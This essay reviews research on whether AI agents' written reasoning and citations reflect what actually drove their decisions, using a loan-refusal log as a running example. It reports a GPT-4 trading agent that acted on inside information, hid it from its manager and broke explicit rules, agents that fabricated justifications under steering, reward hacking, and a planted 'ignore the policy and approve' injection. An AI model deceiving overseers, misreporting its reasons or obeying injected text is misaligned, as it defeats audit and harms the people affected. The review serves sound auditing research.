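*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People may not notice something that influenced them, or may notice it without realising that it had any effect.

In their best-known example, passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares who chose each pair, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, and notes that a replication in 2006 had mixed results. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people gave all sorts of reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

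Barez and colleagues draw a cautious parallel with this work and with studies of people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, in whom the hemisphere that handles language makes up explanations for actions the other hemisphere started. The parallel supports the sceptics in one respect, since it shows that a person can explain a choice sincerely and fluently, answer a direct question about the real cause, and be wrong both times. A sincere tone in a log, or a model's denial that a name affected its decision, is therefore weak evidence.

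But the stocking experiment also shows that researchers can find a cause that nobody reports. The pairs were identical, so each place should have attracted about 25% of the choices if position had no effect. The two places on the right attracted 6 and 15 percentage points more than that, so position must have shifted at least 21 choices in every 100. Statistics on who gets jobs or housing can expose discrimination in the same way, whatever the decision maker says.

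This supports the reply that institutions audit people even though people explain themselves badly. But the figures can't identify which shoppers the position influenced, and that limit matters to an individual applicant. A model has an advantage here because a tester can give it the same application again with only the name changed, while a shopper who chooses again remembers the first choice.

### A statement from an interested party

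Financial auditors question a company's managers even when they don't trust them, but they look for other evidence before relying on the answers, which they call management representations. Ren and colleagues put an agent's reasoning and stated confidence in the same category. The comparison holds even if the model wants nothing, because the system under review wrote the account, the model's training may have favoured text that readers like, and the lender that keeps the log would prefer the log to pass inspection.

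Ren and colleagues point to experiments in which an agent's explanation did not match its conduct. In one, Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of a trader, put it under pressure and passed it inside information. It used the information most of the time, and when it did, it usually hid this from its manager. It made a few illegal trades even when its instructions forbade them in the strongest terms the researchers tried. In another experiment, by Luo and colleagues, agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not necessarily place compliant orders. Likewise, the loan agent's citation of section 4.2 does not guarantee that it followed that section.

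An accurate account can also mislead. Ren and colleagues imagine an agent that reads an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and orders 3,000 shares of Nvidia over five days. The agent says it bought them because an upgrade signals upside, and that may be its real reason. A reviewer finds the problem only by checking the original news feed, which never carried the headline. The agent's records also show 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800 because part of the second order went unfilled.

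In the loan case, DOC-2 might be the payslip of another customer with the same name. The log could then give the true cause of the refusal and still be wrong about the applicant's income. Tests of faithfulness would miss this error, which a call to the employer would catch. Defenders and sceptics argue mostly about whether the log describes the model correctly, so they can easily overlook such errors.

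### Ranking the evidence in the loan log

Ren and colleagues rank evidence by three properties. They ask whether someone declared, observed or inferred it, whether it rests on an observation, a check against a constraint or a test by intervention, and how well it is protected against changes. This gives them five levels, here from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's own account, including its reasoning and stated confidence.
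2. Internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory.
3. Re-performance and stress testing, in which someone runs the agent again on the same or altered inputs.
4. Model inspection, which examines the model's internal workings.
5. External confirmation, such as a broker's or exchange's records.

The loan log has only the first two levels. The table below applies the ranking to each line. It also includes the claim, implied by lines 4 to 7 together, that the ratio was the reason for the refusal.

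| Part of the log | Level now | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1: model version 3.1 ran | Internal record | The model provider's own record of the request |
| Line 2: the agent fetched DOC-1 and DOC-2 | Internal record | The bank and employer confirm that the documents are genuine and belong to the applicant |
| Line 3: the search returned section 4.2 | Internal record | Someone repeats the search on the policy as it stood that day |
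| Line 4: debts of 1,840, income of 4,000 | Agent's account | A reviewer adds up the figures, and the bank and employer confirm them |
| Line 5: 46% | Agent's account | A reviewer redoes the sum |
| Line 6: the limit is 43%, and the application is over it | Agent's account | A reviewer opens section 4.2 |
| Line 7: refuse | Model's output, with an internal record that software carried it out | The applicant's copy of the refusal |
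| Implied: the ratio was the reason | Agent's account | Someone reruns the model with a different ratio, or inspects the model |

Ren and colleagues' rule is that nobody should sign off a stage of the process on the agent's account alone. Each stage should have at least one source of evidence that the agent doesn't control, and they name re-performance, model inspection and external confirmation. They leave internal records off this list, although elsewhere they say the agent cannot change such records. Read strictly, the rule requires outside support even for lines 1 to 3. If the agent could rewrite its tool-call log afterwards, Ren and colleagues would treat the log as another self-report, however detailed it was.

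Most of the table is quick to check. A clerk with the three documents could verify lines 4 to 6 in a few minutes, but the last row would still depend on the agent's account. To test that row, someone has to run the model with different figures, not just redo the sum.

The last row also can't reach the top of the ranking, because no third party observed why the model refused, whereas an employer can confirm a salary. Inspecting a model generally requires open weights or its token probabilities, so a lender that rents a closed model may be unable to do it. Re-performance may then be the best evidence available. The ranking is therefore most useful for facts such as income and least useful for the reason for the refusal, which is what the three views disagree about most.

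### Does the witness know anything?

A sceptic could accept every check in the table and still object to calling the log testimony. People value a witness's statement because the witness was there. The addition example suggests that a model may have no access to its own computation when it explains an answer. If so, line 6 is a guess about the refusal, one that anyone with the lender's policy could have made, and testing it is no different from testing a guess by the clerk.

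The reply is that even a guess can be useful if it is specific. If the logged reason is "The application is over the limit", a tester can start by changing the ratio, and a failed test then reveals a problem with the model or the log. Testers can also measure how reliable a particular model's explanations are over many cases, much as Ren and colleagues would compare stated confidence with results. In their fictional trading record, calls that the agent made with 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time. But logs don't help testers find factors that the logs omit, so a lender that tested only the logged reasons would not think to change the applicant's name.

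Checking every decision would also take more people than most firms have. Ren and colleagues propose a second language model that reads the records, reconstructs events and drafts findings for a human to approve. It couldn't change records, it would cite a record for every finding, and it would come from a different model family from the model it audits, because two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the agent instead audits and repairs its own reasoning before it acts. This might prevent some bad refusals, but by Ren and colleagues' standard it gives an auditor no independent evidence.

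So far, the testimony view is mainly a proposal. Ren and colleagues found only two studies that address audits, incident reviews or supervisory examinations, and no study that records everything needed to reconstruct a decision. One person judged what each study records, often from a summary, so the team calls those results provisional. The team also reports no experiment on whether auditors who use the ranking reach better conclusions.

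### What would decide between the three views

Sceptics and those who treat the logs as testimony differ little in practice, since both want the logs checked against evidence from outside them. They disagree about how much an unchecked log is worth, and both disagree with the defenders about how often logs will pass the checks.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the model used the documents it cites. If the model takes the limit from section 4.2 and still follows the policy when the limit changes, the defenders are right about the citations, the part of the log that most distinguishes it from ordinary reasoning text. If the model recalls 43% from training and attaches a matching citation, that favours the sceptics, even though the citation is correct.

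**Does the written reasoning come before the decision and cause it?** The defenders' view holds only if changing the reasoning would change the refusal. If the model had in effect settled on refusal before line 4, the sceptics are right that the log is a justification. If the answer depends on how difficult the case is, that would favour the testimony view, because an auditor would have to find out which kind of case this was.

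If logs nearly always mention the factors that change decisions, the defenders can treat them as explanations. Frequent omissions favour the sceptics. They also weaken the testimony view if testers have no good way to guess what is missing, but less so if comparing similar applications reveals it.

**Can someone else rebuild the decision from the record and repeat it?** The testimony view depends most on the answer to this question. Mixed answers to the other three are compatible with it, because they are reasons to check each log. But if the same model refuses the application on one run and approves it on the next, a reviewer who changes the ratio and gets an approval can't tell from that run whether the change caused it.

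## Whether the cited documents were the ones the model used

A reviewer who finds the 43% limit in section 4.2 still can't tell from the page whether the model read the figure there or recalled it from training. A model that answers from memory can then cite a document that agrees with its answer, and the better it is at finding such documents, the more often its citations pass the reviewer's check.

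To find out which documents a model used, a tester has to change the model's input and run it again. Researchers have inserted words into passages the model ignored, changed figures in passages it cited, and deleted whole passages.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues, who defined citation faithfulness as requiring a causal influence, also made the first measurement of how often citations fail to meet it. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere built for RAG, and Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the model received five passages, predicted which were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote the answer with them. The probe has four steps:

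1. The model answers a question and cites its passages.
2. The tester copies a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and adds it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated passage isn't evidence for anything. When a model cited such a passage, Wallat and colleagues took this as a sign that it had picked the citation by matching words after determining its answer. In the loan case, a tester could add "policy limit is 43%" to the end of the bank statement and see whether line 6 cites DOC-1 for the limit.

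Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was chosen at random. The figure was 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is the rate at which planted phrases led to a citation, in the condition where this happened most often. The paper summarises it as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, but it doesn't measure the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use, where nobody plants phrases. The percentages also seem to leave out many of the reruns. The model worded some of its new answers differently, and the old phrase came back in only 63% to 70% of reruns. The random condition began with 1,344 questions, of which 936 is 70%. If the 57% leaves out the same kind of rerun, the planted phrase led to a citation in 36% to 40% of all reruns in the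 condition with the 57% rate.

### The missing control

Altering a passage might change a model's citations even if the planted words had no effect. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the probe with a control, in which the model gets the same input without the planted words. They define the attributable rate as

P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted).

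Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. They told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to a passage that the sentence hadn't cited. They then reran the model, found the new sentence that best matched the old one, and looked at its citation. They counted every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared.

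One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the Wikipedia article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

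For passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited, the control rate was zero by construction. Removing the four planted words restores the original input exactly, and because the software always picked the most probable token, the model would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The raw rate is therefore the attributable rate. The same reasoning covers the 57% if Command R+ also ran without randomness. For passages brought in from a different question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control, and the model cited such a passage without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

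The control mattered most for passages that the original answer had already cited for a different sentence. With the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. This rate does not show widespread post-rationalization, because the testers had picked passages the model already cited, and it cited every one of them again without the planted words. On Natural Questions, it cited 58 of 69 passages with the planted words and all 69 without, so planting made a citation less likely. When the testers counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had planted, the rate attributable to planting was between 10.6% and 19.7%, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase itself, so this artifact need not affect their 55%.

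The table below shows the main results, which are the attributable rates for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The last three columns show search agents that other teams trained from the same base model.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
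| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model's rates are far below 57%, and several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. One is the citation rule. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so the altered passage could be cited alongside the original, but under Khan and Bhuyan's rule it had to replace the original.

The rates also vary a good deal between datasets. The first three use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences matters. They warn against quoting a rate from one collection of documents as a property of the model. A lender's policy manual is unlike both Wikipedia and a web page, so the rate for a model using one could be higher or lower than any in the table.

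The three search agents were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and, for R-Search, also steps in its search. None had a significantly lower rate than the base model, so the study gives no evidence that practice at finding answers in documents teaches a model to cite them honestly. None of the differences for Search-R1 or ReSearch was statistically distinguishable from zero. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four datasets, significantly so on RAGTruth, although that difference was no longer significant under two other ways of counting. The study had a good chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, but could have missed a smaller improvement.

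Khan and Bhuyan attribute the result to the reward, which doesn't depend on whether a citation points to the passage the sentence is based on. But the test was unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run several searches of their own. All four models received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The loan agent runs its own searches, which the experiment did not test.

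### Dishonest citation or obedience?

Khan and Bhuyan point out another possible explanation for their results. Their prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages. After the planting, the cartoon summary did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model that cited it may have been following instructions. They suggest checking a sample of cases by hand to see how often each explanation applies, but they haven't done so.

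The second run also may not show whether the citation in the first run was faithful. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document influenced the statement in that run. The model could have used the article about Ledger the first time and the cartoon summary the second time, in which case both citations would be faithful. They acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change which documents the model uses. The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that recalls Heath Ledger's role from training and then picks the best-matching passage might keep citing the article about him, whatever the tester adds to the cartoon summary. The attributable rate is therefore good evidence of how easily a few added words can redirect a citation, but weaker evidence of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

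Looking inside a model is another way to choose between the readings. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", an early part of the network registered that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and this signal strongly affected the decision to cite. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the strongest influences.

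When van Dort and Heuss amplified by 20% the components that favoured citing, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers stayed about as accurate. They conclude that citing can be a separate process that runs alongside answering. This supports the suspicion that models cite by matching names, and it makes obedience less likely as the full explanation. But they located the mechanism in one fairly small model, using short, single-fact questions that all followed one template.

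If the lender's model worked this way, it would cite section 4.2 because the section and the application both concern debt-to-income limits. The citation would usually be correct, and the model would include it whether it got the 43% figure from the section or from training.

### Changing the figure in the document

A more direct test is to change a fact in the documents and see which version the model repeats. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six models and 800 questions whose answers often contain a date or another number. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. For a question about *Smokey and the Bandit*, they changed 1977 to 1952. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages, so they classed the date as coming from memory. For a question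 about the first iPhone, the model wrote that Apple released it in 1967, the date in the altered passages, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was plainly false.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of numbers that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3% in one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. These results partly support the defenders of reasoning logs, since even the worst model took more than four-fifths of its numbers from the documents. But readers couldn't use the citations to tell which numbers came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the sentences that relied on memory carried a citation, about the same share as for other sentences.

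How often a model answers from memory depends on how far the false number is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. A model that rejects an impossible date may have processed the passage rather than ignored it. In about a quarter of its cases at the default distance, the model with 14 billion parameters reported the date in the passages, gave the date from its memory and objected that the source looked wrong. Such an objection in a log would help an auditor because it reveals both sources. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters never wrote one.

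The model ignored the altered passages more often when it already knew the answer. Abbas and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the same questions without any passages, and it could produce the number for 220 of the claims. It ignored the altered passages for 13.2% of these, compared with 2.9% of the 205 numbers it couldn't produce. This suggests that some numbers in the loan log are more likely than others to have come from memory rather than the cited document. The model could hardly have recalled the 4,000 in line 4, because no training text is likely to contain this applicant's income. It could easily have recalled the 43% in line 6, which is a well-known number. Even so, Qwen followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 numbers it could recall.

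Anyone who repeats the test has to change the number everywhere it appears. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues altered the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true date in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the measured rate for the same Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. A tester who changed 43% to 50% in section 4.2 would also have to check the lender's instructions and the application form for the old limit.

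Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that automatically judge whether a passage supports a statement. Given the cited passage, the programs scored 0.53 at telling numbers the model remembered from numbers it took from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They attribute the low score to the model citing passages that agree with what it remembers. That explanation fits ordinary use but not this experiment, where the testers had removed the true number from every passage. A person who read "1952" in the passage and "1977" in the answer would have noticed the contradiction, but the programs missed it. So the result mostly shows that these programs handle numbers badly.

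### Larger and newer models

Lenders in late 2026 can rent much stronger models than these, but there is little evidence about those models. The largest model in any of the tests above, Command R+, dates from 2024. The rising rates in the Qwen family suggest that larger models may rely more on memory. But the largest Qwen model was also the one whose output regularly noted conflicts between its memory and its documents, so a frontier model might ignore more documents, or might more often disclose when it does.

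Abbas and colleagues left out closed frontier models because some of their methods need the probability of each token, which isn't available for those models. A lender could still change a number and rerun a rented model, since that doesn't require token probabilities. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) did include frontier models among the 14 it tested on writing research reports with citations. It measured whether the links worked, whether the pages were relevant and whether they supported the facts in the report, but not whether the model used them. The closest thing to a test in finance is the evidence-removal score in Torres and colleagues' anti-money-laundering study, but that paper doesn't name its models.

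### Removing passages and measuring the change

The planting probe and the altered figures each give a yes-or-no answer. Other methods try to estimate how much each passage contributed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads section 4.2 and writes 34%, no document supports the statement, but a contributive method should still identify section 4.2.

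Their method removes parts of the input and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. Let C be the documents, Q the question and R the response. Let v be a list with a 1 for every sentence of the documents that stays and a 0 for every sentence that goes. The quantity of interest is

f(v) = p(R | the sentences of C that v keeps, Q).

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the context, for example 32 times, and each time computes the probability of the original response without generating new text. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences remain. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Each sentence's weight is its score.

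As an invented example, suppose the loan model writes "43%" with probability 0.98 when it has all its documents. If removing section 4.2 lowers that probability to 0.10, the log-probability drops by 2.28, which is strong evidence that the section mattered. If removing it lowers the probability only to 0.90, the log-probability drops by 0.09.

ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat the alternatives, which included measuring the model's attention to each sentence, in tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A lender could use it to look for sentences such as "ignore the policy and approve" in applicants' files.

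The method is harder to apply to a reasoning log, because the lines build on one another. To score one statement, ContextCite removes documents but keeps everything the model wrote before that statement. When it scores the 46% in line 5, line 4 still contains the figures 1,840 and 4,000, so removing the bank statement would barely change the probability of 46%, even though that percentage ultimately depends on it. The same applies to the refusal, which follows a statement that the application is over the limit. To learn whether a document affected the decision, a tester would have to remove it and have the model write the whole log again.

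A low score is also ambiguous, as it is when a tester deletes a line of reasoning, because the model may have used section 4.2 when it was there and answered from memory when it was removed. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examined this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model further on a set of cybersecurity documents, so that its weights held their content. Then they gave it questions with six passages, three from that set and three from other documents, and tested whether four removal methods could tell the two kinds apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The methods also ranked different passages as most important once the model had learned the content.

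This result calls for caution because Trinh and colleagues labelled what the model had learned rather than what it used. A model trained on a passage doesn't necessarily answer from memory when it sees the passage again. Abbas and colleagues' altered figures come closer to measuring use, and methods that remove passages did poorly there too. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.51 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models.

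Abbas and colleagues got better results from a simpler method, comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without any documents, which scored 0.79 on average. A model that is already confident of 1977 before it sees a passage is more likely to be answering from memory. But most numbers the model could have recalled still came from the documents. If a lender flagged log lines on this basis, more than half of the flags would be false, however few lines it flagged. A high removal score therefore gives an auditor fairly good reason to think that a document mattered, but a low score is only weak evidence that it didn't.

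### Rewarding the use of evidence

If training for correct answers leaves citations unchanged, developers could reward the citations as well. *SelfCite* (2025) has a model propose several citations, tests each by measuring the effect of removing text, and keeps the one that scores best. This raised a standard citation score from 73.8 to 77.5, close to that of Anthropic's commercial citation service. The test results can also be used as a reward to train the model. Trinh and colleagues warn that such a reward can mislead when the model has already learned the fact, because removing a document that supports the statement then has little effect. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) looks for ways to help approaches that need many removals, by estimating the effect of removing each passage with fewer runs of the model.

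The most developed attempt to check this for search agents is VERITAS, introduced by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Correctness*. *Beyond Correctness* assesses an agent's written record on three criteria: whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search rests on what the search returned, and whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. Existing agents did well on the first criterion and worse on the second. Accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on the second or third. One version of Search-R1 answered as accurately as the standard version, but often searched again without discussing what it had just found.

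VERITAS leaves the first question out of training, since agents already did well on it, and adds the other two to the reward:

R = 1.0 × (correct answer) + 0.05 × (reasoning rests on retrieved text) + 0.02 × (answer appears in reasoning).

A language model has to judge the second term. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples, and Xu and colleagues trained a smaller model on most of these labels to give the reward. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. They also found that timing mattered. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions for the version of VERITAS that rewards only correct answers and the use of retrieved text.

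| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning rests on retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, reward for answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| VERITAS, evidence reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| VERITAS, evidence reward phased in later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

With both extra rewards, the share of answers that appeared in the preceding reasoning rose from 80.8% to 87.0%, and 44.5% of answers were correct. Xu and colleagues interpret the middle row as reward hacking, where the agent learns to satisfy the judge at the expense of the task. That agent was still about as accurate as Search-R1, so the early reward kept it from improving but didn't make it worse.

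These gains show that developers can train an agent to write reasoning that fits its documents without losing accuracy, but they show less about whether the agent uses the documents. The model that gave the reward also scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write what that model scores highly. More importantly, that model only compares the reasoning with the text of the documents. A loan agent that recalls the 43% limit from memory, retrieves section 4.2 and writes "The policy limit is 43%" would get full marks without using the section. Khan and Bhuyan tested Search-R1 and ReSearch but not the agent that VERITAS produced, so it isn't known whether that agent's citations are harder to move.

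Khan and Bhuyan propose using their probe in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would reward a causal property without needing a judge, but if the obedience reading is right, it would also penalize models for citing a passage that contains what they wrote. Rewarding a model for repeating altered figures would avoid this problem, but a model trained that way might accept a 1967 date for the iPhone, or a forged payslip, without comment.

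## Whether the written reasoning comes before the decision and causes it

The loan agent wrote its reasons before its refusal, but it had all its documents before writing either, so it may already have been heading for a refusal when it started line 4. In experiments, researchers have looked for a model's decision in its internal state before it starts writing, and have changed the writing to see whether the decision changes too.

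### Finding the decision before the first word

Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from one such list. To build one for the loan agent, a tester would save the activations at the last token before line 4 for thousands of applications and record which ones the agent refused. The tester would then fit a weight for each number so that ŷ = σ(w·x) is close to 1 for refusals and close to 0 for approvals. Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe is usually tested on applications it hasn't seen and scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random approval, which is 0.5 for guessing.

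Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether an agent would call a tool. They gave two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks together with the available tools. Only some of the requests warranted a tool call. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

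A probe shows that the activations contain information about the choice, but the model may not use that information. Activation steering tests whether it does by altering the activations while the model runs. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations separately for cases that ended in a tool call (μ₊) and cases that didn't (μ₋), and took the difference v = μ₊ − μ₋. They then added αv to the activations at one layer, where a positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how many choices flipped under the strongest push, out of 100 new cases for each direction.

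| Model | Benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push of similar size in an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, flipped nothing.

The reasoning that the models wrote after a flip matters most to an auditor. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but went on to treat the volume control as the way to play the song. It concluded, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and called the tool. Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. They agreed on how to classify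 58 of Qwen's flips towards a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen had invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish to support the call.

When steering flipped a decision in the other direction, the written reasoning could look diligent. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally passed the city to a search tool. Under steering, its reasoning raised the concern that the tool's example included a state as well as a city, and it asked the user for more detail. If something inside the loan model similarly pushed it towards refusal, the log might read as though a careful agent had found a payslip incomplete.

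### What an early signal leaves open

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a choice before they deliberate in text. The probe results support that, but the steering results support a weaker claim, because the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote. The steering may have changed the reasoning, which may then have changed the choice. Qwen changed its choice more often when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly (62% versus 29% in the largest case). Part of the steering's effect may have come through the written reasoning, although a longer text also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

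The two models are also small, and the choice is a simple yes or no that a reader could often guess from the request. Similarly, anyone who sees the loan applicant's figures and the limit can correctly predict a refusal, even if the model reached its decision only by working through the sum in writing. A good probe score should therefore be compared with how well the input text alone predicts the decision, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't make that comparison.

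In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak up or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicting the decision from the model's activations scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. In this task, the decision seems to have formed while the model wrote its reasoning.

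They then trained a copy of the model to give its decision directly. The probe could now detect the decision at the outset, with a score of 0.997. The decisions also improved, scoring 0.620 on a version of F1, compared with 0.536 for the original model with reasoning. When the researchers had the copy reason before deciding, that score fell to 0.367. A lender may be tempted to train its agent on past loan decisions alone because the decisions may become more accurate, but they may also stop depending on the agent's reasoning.

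Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning short, which changed many decisions. Replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more of them. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format the model was used to, rather than from removing the content of the reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning pulled decisions back towards the original ones, so the content also had an effect, which they describe as modest but reliable.

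### Easy questions and hard ones

Differences in task difficulty explain much of the disagreement. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) probed five models of up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On questions about whether a behaviour was socially acceptable, the probes scored at least 0.99 before any reasoning, and writing out the reasoning barely improved accuracy. On logical deduction, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88, and writing out the reasoning usually improved accuracy, raising it from 65.4% to 89.6% for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

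The pattern also holds in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared a probe with a second language model that saw only the reasoning so far and had to identify which answer that reasoning had reached. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often identify R1's answer from the beginning, while the second model could do so only later. In 215 of 522 such cases, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved together. For R1, the average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the gaps differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

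R1 still genuinely changed its answer while reasoning about some of the easier questions. When it was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, it first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2. Partway through, its reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same point.

Boppana and colleagues also found that larger models in the DeepSeek family reached their final answers earlier on the same questions, probably because they contain more knowledge. If the same holds in lending, each upgrade of the lender's model would make more applications easy for it, and more of its logs would be written after it had reached a decision.

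Even on hard problems, part of the written reasoning may not affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and made it answer immediately. They kept only cases where the reasoning had helped. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended, and then stayed high. That sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a version of Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

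They then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to contest maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion, because in the first condition they also removed all the later text, where the model might have caught the error. Still, the sentences after the jump often contained doubts and double-checks that had little effect on the answer. A line in the loan log such as "Let me verify the income again" could make the agent look careful even if it had no chance of changing the refusal.

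### Why some tasks can't be done without the text

Difficulty should matter because a language model computes each token by passing activations through a fixed number of layers. The result of a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back as input. A computation with a long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the results. For a model with L layers, D activations per token and T tokens of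 text, the depth grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D).

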